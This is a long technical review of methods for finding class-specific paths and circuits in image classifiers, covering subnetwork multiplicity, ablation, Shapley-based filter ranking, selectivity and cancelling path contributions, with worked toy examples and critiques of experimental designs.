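Qiu and colleagues extracted the class paths of a ResNet at several stages of its training and describe three phases. In the first, the share of synapses and weights on the paths stays the same while the paths of different classes become more similar. In the second, both shares fall rapidly, and the similarity between classes stays about the same for synapses but falls for weights. In the third, the share of synapses stops falling and the share of weights rises a little, while the similarity for weights continues to fall. They interpret the first phase as memorising the training images and the second as compression, in line with an existing theory of training. They see the classes' paths becoming more specialised from the second phase on.

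The falling shares complicate that interpretation, because smaller sets overlap less by chance. If each class path went from a random 40% of the weights to a random 20%, the expected similarity would fall from 0.25 to 0.11 without any specialisation. The falling similarity for weights in the middle phase could therefore be an effect of size. For synapses, similarity stayed constant while the share shrank, so the classes overlapped more relative to chance. The last phase is better evidence for specialisation, because the similarity for weights fell even though their share rose, which by chance alone would have increased it.

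These measurements compare classes with one another at each stage, but they don't compare one class's path across stages. All the synapses in the "cat" path could therefore be replaced between two stages while its size and its similarity to the "dog" path stayed the same. Something like this may happen in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises a study that followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training and found that individual components could change while the overall algorithm remained stable.

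The backward rule also finds paths in an untrained network, since every neuron has some largest products. Finding a path therefore doesn't by itself show that training has organised the network by class.

### Many subnetworks with the same output

These changes would matter less if the methods were all approximating one true path. It is easiest to check whether one exists in networks small enough to try every possibility. In the toy network, there are 16 ways to choose among the four hidden neurons, and six of them preserve the output of 3. Two of the six, {a2, e} and {a1, d}, tie for smallest. If we exclude d because it is inactive for this image, only {a2, e} and {a1, a2, e} remain, so there is a single smallest path, {a2, e}.

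Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small fully connected network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has 18 connections, so it has at most 2^18, or 262,144, possible subnetworks. They ran these one by one as separate networks and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. That is a tiny share of the possible subnetworks, but it shows that many different subnetworks of this network can do the task.

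They repeated the experiment with different random seeds and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. They counted every combination of a subnetwork and a way of interpreting its neurons as logic gates. The median count rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The same effect might reduce the count in an ImageNet classifier, which has to separate 1,000 classes, but the count in these networks was still far above one.

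They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, with 21 synapses, contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked on the training images. The first layers were too large to search, but any subnetwork that works there can be combined with each of the 3,209.

These subnetworks had to be right on all of the data, whereas a path for a single image only has to preserve one prediction. Any subnetwork that is right on every image also meets this easier condition, so there should be at least as many output-preserving paths for one image, and usually more. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

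Their removals can activate dead neurons, as pruning does, so some of the 85 subnetworks may have used routes that the full network never used. Excluding those subnetworks would shorten the list, as it does in the toy network, but it wouldn't remove alternatives that arise from duplicates, such as the two deer-head channels that Cao and colleagues found.

An older paper, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019), shows how much can be achieved by selecting weights without training them. They gave every weight a fixed random value and a score, used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent on the training images.

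| Network | Weights | Parameters used | Top-1 accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, best 30% of weights | random | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50, best 30% of weights | random | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

With all its random weights in place, such a network only guesses. Choosing which weights to use was enough to match a trained ResNet-34.

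Their argument is that if each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of working, the probability that none works is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. The same reasoning applies to critical paths. There are about 10^725 ways to choose 571 of VGG-16's 4,224 channels, so even if only one in 10^700 preserved the prediction for a photograph, there would still be about 10^25 such sets. Wang and colleagues' finding that some set of this size works is therefore less surprising than it sounds, particularly since the gates can also rescale the channels.

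The comparison is limited because Ramanujan and colleagues optimised millions of scores on the whole training set for 100 epochs, while Wang and colleagues take 30 steps on one image. One could test how much the gates can do by selection alone by optimising them on a photograph of a cat for "car wheel" instead of the network's own prediction. If a seventh of the channels were enough for that too, reproducing "cat" with a seventh of the channels would be weak evidence of how the network recognises cats.

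The selected subnetworks can vary with settings and methods without being arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices used to find a circuit in a language model, including the objective, the way of removing components and the size threshold. The circuits were clearly more stable than random circuits of the same size, but their instability score was only about a third lower (0.27 compared with 0.42). The same comparison between critical paths and random paths of the same size would show whether critical paths do any better.

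### Retraining the network or slightly changing the image

There doesn't seem to be a published study that retrains a convolutional classifier with another random seed and compares the critical paths. Żukowska and colleagues vary the seeds for extraction, not training. The closest evidence comes from small networks trained on group composition, a mathematical task similar to adding hours on a clock. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, these networks consistently learned the same algorithm, but their representations varied from seed to seed.

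Comparing the paths of two trained networks takes an extra step because channel numbers are arbitrary. Swapping two channels along with their connected weights doesn't change the network's output, so one training run may put an ear detector in channel 12 and another may put it in channel 300. Even if both networks used the same features, comparing channel numbers directly would give roughly the chance value, about 0.07 for paths that keep 13.51% of the channels. One would first have to pair up the channels whose activations are most strongly correlated across a few thousand images.

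Small changes to the image might also change the path. The comparisons with adversarial images don't test this separately, because those images also change the prediction. There is no comparison with a harmless change, such as shifting the photograph by one pixel or making it slightly brighter.

Under the backward rule, even a harmless change to an image could alter the path. Suppose a neuron's two products are 5.0 and 4.9. At θ = 0.5 the target is 4.95, so the rule keeps only the first. If a small change in brightness swaps the two values, the rule keeps only the second, and the two paths share nothing at that step. At θ = 0.9 it keeps both products in either case, but a higher threshold also lets in weak contributors. In the toy network, suppose the image changes so that a1 = 3.2 and a2 = 1.5. Then d = 0.2, e = 2.25 and the output is 2.45. At θ = 0.5 the path is still {a2, e}, but at θ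 = 0.95 it grows to all four neurons because e alone falls just short of the target.

A test could cover both kinds of change with the same images. For each photograph, one would extract a path four times:

- from the same network with other starting values or another order of removal
- from a harmlessly altered copy with nearly the same class probabilities
- from another photograph of the same class
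- from a photograph of a similar class

The Jaccard similarities to the original path should fall in that order, and the gaps should be wide compared with the spread within each group. Random paths that keep the same share of channels in each layer would give the lower limit. Repeating the test on, say, five networks that differ only in their random seed would show whether the gaps are specific to one training run. After matching channels between networks, one could also check whether the path for "tabby cat" in one network resembles the path for "tabby cat" in another more than it resembles the path for "tiger cat" there.

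## Removing a class's channels to see which classes suffer

Jaccard similarity compares the lists of channels that a method selects. It doesn't measure what the network can do without those channels, so it can't show that a path belongs to a class. Suppose the paths for "tabby cat" and "school bus" share 90% of their channels. The other 10% of the cat path may still contain everything the network uses to tell cats from other objects. Two paths with no channels in common may both be unnecessary, because other channels duplicate their work.

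Ablation can test whether a path is specific to a class, but this requires measuring the fall in accuracy for both the target class and the other classes. If removing the cat channels lowers accuracy on cats from 80% to 20% and leaves the other classes unchanged, the channels are specific to cats. If accuracy instead falls by 60 points on every class, the channels are important for all of them. Wang and colleagues removed the channels with the largest gates but made only the first measurement, since they didn't test one image's channels on other images.

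Accuracy over all classes is a crude substitute for the second measurement. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so getting every image of one class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points. If ten related classes also fell from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy would drop by only another 0.4 points, which is easy to overlook.

### Removing one channel

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed channels one at a time from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Since the overall fall is an average over 365 classes, the falls in each class add up to roughly 73 points, and these two classes account for about half of that.

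Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring", so the channel seems to matter for a small family of classes. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point.

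The largest of 365 changes will look sizeable even if all of them are noise. As a control, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activations, so that each new direction mixed many channels, and removed one direction at a time. Removing a real channel generally hurt the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did.

They also removed several channels in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most. Averaged over the classes, the target class lost about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, from an initial 50 or so. Removing random channels had a negligible effect. For these groups they report only the fall in the target class, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of removing ten channels is as specific to the class as that of removing one.

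### Dividing the accuracy among the filters

Removing channels one at a time misses the importance of channels that duplicate each other. In the toy network, a ranking by single removals would give both a1 and a2 a score of zero, because either can supply the output alone. The Shapley value credits both because it includes the cases in which the other is already missing.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) extend this idea to a whole network. They divide the network's performance on many images among all its filters, whereas Khakzar and colleagues divided the output for one image among the neurons of one layer. The formula is the same, except that a performance score V, such as the accuracy on all classes or on one class, replaces the output. To remove a filter, they replace its output with a constant, its average output over a set of validation images.

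Ghorbani and Zou's main experiments use Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, so computing each filter's exact value is infeasible. They estimate it by removing the filters one by one in a random order, recording how much performance falls when each is removed, and averaging each filter's results over many orders.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The first is to stop removing filters in a given order once the network has lost most of its accuracy, and to give the remaining filters a contribution of zero for that order. Removing about a tenth of the filters at random destroys most of Inception-v3's accuracy, so this saves roughly nine tenths of the runs. As a result, the score reflects a filter's effect while most of the network is intact, and provides little information about what the filter could do in a small subnetwork.

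The second shortcut works because they need to find only the 100 most valuable filters, not an exact value for each one. They keep a confidence interval around each estimate and stop sampling a filter when its interval no longer contains the 100th-largest value. If that value is 0.004, a filter with an interval from 0.010 to 0.014 is safely in the top 100, and one with an interval from 0 to 0.002 is safely out. A filter with an interval from 0.003 to 0.006 needs more samples. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

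### The filters that one class needs

Ghorbani and Zou first used overall accuracy as the performance metric V. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change the accuracy. The high-value filters are critical to the network in general, and many are in the early layers.

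For the class-specific experiment, V was the share of one class's images that the network classifies correctly. The experiment excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, about 3,440 filters, and ranked the rest. For each of four classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters, 0.23% of the network's total, sharply reduced accuracy on that class but left overall accuracy intact.

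They compared this with rankings by the size of a filter's weights, the size of its response and the fall in accuracy when it alone is removed. The Shapley ranking was more effective overall. For carousels, they also give figures for conductance, a method that applies integrated gradients to hidden neurons:

| Filters removed | Accuracy on carousels, Shapley ranking | Accuracy on carousels, conductance ranking |
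|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 64% |
| 20 | 8% | 40% |

These percentages come from 25 test images, so 8% is two carousel images and 40% is ten. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but the table covers only one class.

The overall result is less informative because Ghorbani and Zou had already excluded the 20% of filters whose removal would hurt the whole network, so overall accuracy was unlikely to fall much. The experiment shows that a class can depend on a few filters that the network as a whole doesn't need, but not that the filters a class needs most are specific to it, since these may be among the excluded 20%. It would help to rank all the filters the same way and report how many of a class's top 40 are also in the top 40 for other classes.

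Overall accuracy would also hide damage to related classes. One of the critical filters for "zebra" responds to diagonal stripes, which could also help recognise a tiger. For "dumbbell", one critical filter responds to dumbbell-like shapes and another to people with visible arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. A filter can therefore be necessary for a class without detecting any part of the object.

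Ghorbani and Zou also used the method against adversarial attacks, setting V to the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on normal images. Removing 16 filters reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and the accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can still fool the modified network.

### Cutting a one-class network out of VGG-16

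Yu and colleagues did the opposite, keeping a class's filters and removing the others. They scored each filter by multiplying its mean activation on images of the class by the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to the filter's activations. They kept the top 52 filters in each of the last six convolutional layers. In the first of the deepest layers, the filters with the highest activation for cats also tended to have the largest gradients. Images generated to maximise the response of the top three filters showed cat-like patterns.

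They used each reduced network, without retraining it, to decide whether an image belonged to one class, such as cats. On average, the ten networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others. The model shrank from 59.0 MB to 11.4 MB.

The second figure, which Xie and colleagues' test of merged paths lacked, shows that these networks do distinguish their class from the rest. But CIFAR-10 has nine times as many images of other classes as of any one class. With 1,000 cats and 9,000 other images, the average rates would give 986 correct acceptances and 990 wrong ones, so about half of the images labelled "cat" would be something else.

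Yu and colleagues concluded that filters in the higher layers learn features exclusive to one or a few classes. The reduced networks show that a class's filters are nearly sufficient to recognise it when the lower layers are complete. To show that the filters are also exclusive, one would remove the 52 cat filters from each of the six layers and check that the network still recognises dogs.

### Selectivity, contribution and necessity

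Yu and colleagues partly choose filters by how strongly they respond to a class. Whether such filters matter more to the network was already in dispute in 2018. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a channel's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the channel's mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the other classes. A channel with a mean of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A channel that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1, and a channel that responds equally to all classes has 0.

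They then removed channels and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the correlation between selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

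Zhou and colleagues replied that Morcos and colleagues should have measured damage to individual classes, not to overall accuracy. They confirmed that removing selective channels reduces overall accuracy less than removing other channels, but found that it does more damage to the class that suffers most. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 for this relationship and notes that many highly selective channels were unimportant. When Zhou and colleagues used selectivity to predict which of the 365 classes a channel's removal would hurt most, they were right 38% of the time, far better than guessing.

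A small example shows how selectivity, contribution and necessity can differ. Suppose the last hidden layer has four channels, P, Q, R and S, each reduced to one number. The cat score is Q + R + S, the dog score is always 9, and P isn't connected to either score. The network predicts the class with the higher score.

| Channel | Activation on cats | Activation on dogs | Selectivity | Contribution to a cat's score | Cats misclassified without it |
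|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | all |
| R | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | none |
| S | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | none |

A cat gets a cat score of 14 with all channels present. Removing either R or S lowers the score to 10, and the network still classifies the cat correctly. Removing Q lowers it to 8, and the network misclassifies the cat as a dog. Dogs get a cat score of at most 6 whichever channel is removed, so the network always classifies them correctly. Q is therefore necessary for cats but not for dogs, although it responds equally to both. P is perfectly selective for cats but irrelevant to the classification. R and S are selective and contribute to the score, and the network can lose either one but not both.

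Selecting a path by contribution would give Q, R and S here, while choosing class-selective channels would give P, R and S. Ablating one channel at a time identifies only Q, which matches neither list.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective channels at all. Ablation can't answer this because it removes channels from a network that has learned to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos instead added the average selectivity to the training loss, with a factor that either rewards or penalises it. They left the output layer out of the average because it has to be selective.

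With normal training, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, reached 51.57% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and had an average selectivity of 0.35. A moderate penalty on selectivity reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with normal training. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting, to about 25% at the strongest. In a VGG-16-like network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of ten lowered accuracy by only about 1 point.

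The penalty might have shifted selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels, which it doesn't act on directly. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the weighted combination of channels with the highest selectivity in each network. This upper limit also fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty seems to have reduced selectivity and not just moved it.

These results weaken the idea that a classifier must have channels reserved for each class. But they come from penalised networks, so they don't show that an ordinary network works without such channels. A channel with low selectivity, like channel Q, can also still be necessary for a particular class. Repeating Zhou and colleagues' class-by-class ablations on the penalised networks would test directly whether they have channels like this.

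Training choices also affect how selective channels are for particular classes. Morcos and colleagues found lower selectivity in networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalization and dropout, which switches off random channels during training, both spread information about a class over more channels. A class path in AlexNet may therefore be more distinct than one in a modern network, even if the extraction method is the same. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating selective neurons does more damage in the first epochs of training than later.

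### Circuits for classes in 2025 and 2026

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent experiment to a two-measurement test on a convolutional network, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They used integrated gradients to compute how much each channel in a block of ResNet-50 contributes to the top class score, for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to express each image's contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns. For each class, they found the pattern most closely correlated with it and removed the channels with the largest weights in that pattern.

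For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, selected using the two patterns most correlated with the class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that was accurate only on black widows. Across many classes, removing channels chosen by contribution harmed the target class more selectively than removing channels chosen by activation, as the example with P and Q suggests. The effect grew sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks, which fits the earlier finding that class-specific filters are more common in deeper layers.

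Melander and colleagues compared each target class with a randomly chosen other class, which is usually unrelated. Removing the black widow channels might also damage similar classes, such as "tarantula" or "barn spider", and this comparison would usually miss that. They also identified the patterns and measured the damage on images from the same validation set, so the patterns may be somewhat tailored to those images.

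The results for vision transformers are more mixed. Melander and colleagues' ablations were less effective in them than in convolutional networks. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing its circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random nodes lowered it by 0.81 points. This comparison shows that the circuits matter, but not which classes they matter to.

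Żukowska and colleagues found class circuits that kept nearly perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the connections. They measured this accuracy only on images of that class, so the result has the same weakness as Xie and colleagues' test. Żukowska and colleagues' strongest evidence for specificity comes from an attack in which someone adds a written word to a photograph, and CLIP often names the word instead of the object. Suppressing the circuit for this behaviour reduced the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect.

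Anani and colleagues give an example similar to the dumbbell and the arms. The ordinary circuit for "digital watch" included neurons that respond to hands and wrists. Their certified circuit left these out and was 34% smaller and 26% more accurate. They also report that certified circuits reach 94% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, where the full model reaches only 7%. This improvement is suspiciously large. If each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, removing the neurons for competing classes would raise its accuracy even if it became worse at telling the classes apart.

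Together, these studies support the earlier finding that a few channels can matter much more to one class than to another class chosen at random. None of them gives the damage to the classes most similar to the target class, which one would expect to share some of its channels.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a better design on a language model, Gemma-2-2B. It removes the circuit for each of six tasks in turn and measures the damage to all six. One multiple-choice task and two sets of science questions lost 55 to 72% of their accuracy when their own circuits were removed. They still lost 26 to 31% when another task's circuit was removed, so a large part of the damage wasn't specific to the task. For circuits made of larger components, such as attention heads, the two kinds of damage were about equal on average.

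In an image classifier, the same design would remove the zebra path and measure accuracy on both zebras and carousels, then do the same with the carousel path. Some classes are fragile because the network recognizes them by only a small margin, and their accuracy may fall after almost any removal. A large drop for zebras alone is therefore weak evidence that the path is specific to zebras. If removing the zebra path lowered accuracy more on zebras than on carousels, and removing the carousel path did the opposite, fragility couldn't explain both results.

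### What to put in a removed channel's place

Setting a channel to zero deletes its information, but it can also give the next layer a combination of inputs that no image produces. If a channel is usually around 5 and the next layer's constants have adjusted to that, a value of zero shifts every sum that includes the channel. The resulting errors may come from this shift rather than the missing information, and they may affect the classes with the smallest margins first.

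Ghorbani and Zou replace the output with its average for this reason. But when Morcos and colleagues tested both options on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average did significantly more damage than zero. This may be because many neurons output zero on most images. If a neuron's output is 0 on nine images out of ten and 5 on the tenth, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes. Neither choice is neutral for every neuron, so an ablation result is more convincing if it holds for both.

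Replacing the signal with one from a similar image, as Żukowska and colleagues do with their painted-over photographs, avoids giving any single connection an impossible value. But the network then receives some signals from a photograph with the object and others from one without it, and this mixture may never occur in normal use.

The number of removed channels also matters. Inception-v3 loses nearly all its accuracy when about a tenth of its filters are removed at random, even when each removed filter is fixed at its average. An ablation of that size can't distinguish a class's filters from any others. Forty filters are far fewer than that, but an experiment that removes a whole class path with a tenth or more of the channels needs a comparison with random removals of the same number of channels in each layer, measured on the same classes.

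## Paths that cancel one another

If removing a channel barely changes a class score, the channel may have little influence, or it may raise the score along some paths and lower it by about the same amount along others. Complete Path Contribution, a method developed by Liu and colleagues at Stanford, can tell these cases apart because it gives every single-chain path its own positive or negative score.

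### Scoring one chain

The method compares an image with a baseline input, such as an all-black image, and moves from one to the other in a straight line. At a fraction α of the way, a pixel has the value x′ + α(x − x′), where x′ is its baseline value. For a chain from pixel x through neurons h₁ and h₂ to the output y, the contribution is

C = ∫ (∂y/∂h₂) · (∂h₂/∂h₁) · (∂h₁/∂x) · (x − x′) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

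Each derivative measures how strongly one unit on the chain responds to the unit before it. The product of the derivatives is the effect that a small change in the pixel has on the output through this chain alone.

By the chain rule, a small step in α changes the output by the sum of these products over all chains. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, so the contributions of all chains sum exactly to that difference. Liu and colleagues call this property completeness.

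In the toy network from the first section, d = ReLU(a1 − 2·a2), e = ReLU(1.5·a2) and y = d + e. Take a1 and a2 as the inputs, with values of 5 and 2 and a baseline of zero. Then d = 1, e = 3 and y = 4, and three chains contribute:

- a1 → d → y: 5
- a2 → d → y: −4
- a2 → e → y: 3

The chains' contributions sum to 4, as they should. A neuron's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the chains that pass through it, so d gets 5 − 4 = 1 and a2 gets −4 + 3 = −1. A channel's contribution is the sum over its neurons, and a pixel's is its ordinary integrated gradient. The neuron contributions in each layer also sum to 4, so one can compare cancellation among neurons, among synapses and among chains on the same scale. The neuron scores are closely related to NeuronIntGrad, but the straight line runs through the pixels instead of through a hidden layer's activations.

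Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already used an equivalent formula in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, and had required the influences of all paths to add up to the influence of the input. They also found paths of opposite sign. For example, if a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb, the subject favours the plural verb along one main path, while the noun favours the singular verb along an equivalent path. The model can choose the wrong verb if the second path outweighs the first. Liu and colleagues add a comparison of cancellation at different levels and a way to search for the strongest chains.

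### What the baseline reveals

The baseline determines which effects the scores can show. With the toy network's original input (a1 = 3, a2 = 2) and a baseline of zero, d stays dead along the whole line. Both chains through d therefore get a score of zero, even though a2 keeps d dead. If one neuron completely suppresses another, the suppressed neuron may not show up in the scores.

Suppose the baseline is instead a1 = 3 and a2 = 0, so that only a2 changes. The output is 3 at both ends of the path. Since d is active only until α reaches 0.75, the chain from a2 through d contributes −2 × 2 × 0.75 = −3, and the chain through e contributes 3. The total for a2 is zero, consistent with the earlier observation that ablating a2 leaves the output at 3. But the separate contributions show that a2 replaces one source of the output with another.

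Liu and colleagues use a different toy function, d = a + b − a·b, in which a neuron c computes the product a·b. If each input is 0 or 2, the output is 2 when exactly one input is 2 and 0 otherwise, making the function a continuous version of "exclusive or". With a baseline of zero, the direct chain from a to d contributes a. The derivative of c with respect to a is α·b, which averages b/2 along the line, so the chain through c contributes −ab/2.

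The total for a is a − ab/2, which is zero whenever b = 2. With a = b = 2, the two chains from each input contribute 2 and −2, so both inputs have a total of zero. Yet setting a to zero changes the output from 0 to 2, so a total contribution of zero does not mean that a unit is safe to remove.

Liu and colleagues also compare the scores with path patching, which gives one path the baseline signal and records how much the output changes. For a = b = 2, patching only the chain from a through c changes the output by 4. If the chain from b through c already carries the baseline signal, patching the chain from a has no effect, because the product is zero either way. The size of the chain's contribution, −2, is the average of these two changes, and the minus sign means that the chain lowers the output. The contribution equals the Shapley value in this example, but not in every network.

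### Finding the strongest chains

Scoring every chain is possible only in small networks, so Liu and colleagues search for the k chains with the largest contributions, positive or negative. The search builds chains from the input and keeps a list of unfinished ones. For each, it computes an upper bound on the size of the contribution that any completed version could make, and it always extends the chain with the highest bound.

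Suppose there are two unfinished chains, and α takes only one value. The first has a product of 4 so far, and the rest of the chain can multiply it by at most 0.5, so its bound is 2. The second has a product of 3, and the rest can multiply it by at most 1, so its bound is 3. The search extends the second and finds a complete chain with a contribution of 3. No chain that starts with the first can exceed 2, so the search has found the strongest chain without extending the first.

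In practice α takes several values, 32 in most of the speed tests. The search computes a separate bound for each value and adds the bounds. The total can be too high because the best continuation at one value of α may be poor at another. The answer is still correct, but the search extends some chains unnecessarily.

In the twelve-layer network from the first section, the search found the 100,000 strongest of the roughly 10^28 chains in 11 minutes on a laptop. Memory use peaked at 80 GB on a machine with 36 GB. The search isn't guaranteed to stay fast on other networks. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't yet scale to the largest models, and that good bounds are harder to find when each step of a chain is a whole channel.

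Simpler searches are less reliable. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), which studies a language model, starts with broad sets of paths and narrows them greedily. Liu and colleagues tested a related shortcut that follows only the most important neurons in each layer. On a network with three hidden layers, the shortcut had to list roughly 10,000 times as many chains as they had asked for to include all of the strongest ones. Many strong chains apparently run through neurons whose net contribution is unremarkable.

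### A neuron that is active but seems to do nothing

The most detailed result on image classification comes from a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Liu and colleagues chose neuron 13 of the first hidden layer because it was often active and generally important, but its activation poorly predicted its contribution.

This neuron is active on images of a 3 but contributes almost nothing to the score for "3". On images of other digits, it consistently lowers that score. The neuron is connected to the score by 16,384 chains through the other two hidden layers. On images of a 3, the chains that raise the score and the chains that lower it almost cancel. Each group is about as strong as the corresponding group for "9", whose score the neuron raises, and for "8", whose score it lowers. The small net contribution to "3" is therefore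 due to cancellation rather than weak chains.

Liu and colleagues picked this neuron because it was unusual, so the test on the rest of the layer is more important. For every neuron in the first hidden layer, and for all 100 combinations of a digit in the image and a digit's score, they compared the gross contribution (the sum of its parts' absolute values) with the net contribution. The ratio of gross to net was about three times as large for chains as for the neuron's synapses. Networks trained from three random seeds gave almost the same distribution.

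Some increase is unavoidable, because splitting a sum into smaller parts can never reduce its gross size. If a synapse's contribution were the sum of 128 chains of equal strength and random sign, the gross would typically be about 14 times the net. The threefold increase is well below that, so the network need not have learned this cancellation. Taking the same measurement on an untrained network would show how much of it is learned.

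The results also held up under other checks. Replacing the black baseline with grey, white or the average image hardly changed the amount of cancellation in neuron 13, and the strongest chains mostly stayed the same. Patching all of neuron 13's positive chains at once changed the scores by about as much as their summed contributions predicted, and the same was true of its negative chains.

Liu and colleagues also report that chains give a sparser description than neurons. Half of the output comes from fewer than 0.1% of the chains, compared with about 1% of a layer's synapses or nearly 10% of its neurons. But an explanation that lists chains can be much longer, because 0.1% of the network's 1.6 billion chains is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is 13 neurons.

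### Attention heads across four classes

For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues scored pairs of attention heads in different blocks of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They used the 50 validation images from each of four classes (pill bottle, mailbag, tape player and convertible). Signals can pass through a head in a block or bypass it, and most of the class score came from paths that bypassed the heads in at least one of the two blocks. Paths through a head in both blocks contributed little on net because their positive and negative parts were similar in size and cancelled.

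The head pairs with the largest average contributions were largely the same in all four classes, which suggests that these heads do partly the same thing across classes. The paper gives no overlap score, and four classes is a small sample.

Liu and colleagues also describe patterns of head pairs that change sign between images of the same class. Such sign changes would be a problem for any class path built from averages, but the evidence for them is weaker than it sounds. They found the patterns with principal component analysis, apparently after subtracting the class average. This subtraction makes each pattern's strength average zero over the images, so it must be positive for some and negative for others, even if no head pair's total contribution ever changes sign.

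### Cancellation in convolutional networks

The paper's only convolutional network predicts the activity of 36 cells in a mouse's retina from films of natural scenes, rather than classifying images. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels, so each cell has 256 channel chains. The median ratio of gross to net contribution across the cells was 6.2, and the range was 2.7 to 12.8. At the median, the positive chains would add up to 3.6 times the output, and the negative ones would subtract 2.6 times the output.

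Liu and colleagues also compared this network with a copy retrained from another random seed, which seems not to have been done for convolutional classifiers. They measured how similarly the chains' contributions changed over time, using a measure that doesn't depend on how the channels are numbered. The similarity was 0.91, against 0.03 for a control in which they shifted one of the recordings in time. The chains' dominant patterns also differed by cell type, with a similarity of 0.35 within a type and 0.18 between cells that respond to increasing light and cells that respond to decreasing light. These results are encouraging for critical paths, but a model with 256 channel chains is far simpler than VGG-16.

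For an ordinary convolutional classifier, the best evidence of cancellation is at the channel level. Melander and colleagues used CODEC (contribution decomposition), the method behind their "black widow" ablations in ResNet-50. It computes a contribution at every position of a channel and adds them up, which gives the same channel score as summing chains. Before adding, they separated the positive positions from the negative ones. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also had large negative totals. This relationship weakened with depth, so a channel's net score hides less cancellation in late layers.

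This measures cancellation between image positions only. The chains at a single position can also cancel and leave it with a small score, so the true amount of cancellation is at least as large as these totals indicate.

CODEC then discards much of this information, because its sparse autoencoder receives only the channels with a positive net contribution. Melander and colleagues acknowledge that later work could include the negative ones. Training the autoencoder from another random seed gave nearly identical groups of channels, although the ResNet-50 stayed the same. In the later layers, removing the channels of a group associated with all dog breeds left the network unable to recognise dogs but largely able to recognise other classes.

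In a vision transformer, the same tests gave a clearer sign of inhibition. Melander and colleagues removed the units whose activations were most closely associated with a class. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt other classes more than the class itself. Some units that are active for a class therefore seem to inhibit it, so a path made of the most active units could include some that lower the score it is meant to explain.

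### One neuron per layer in a vision transformer

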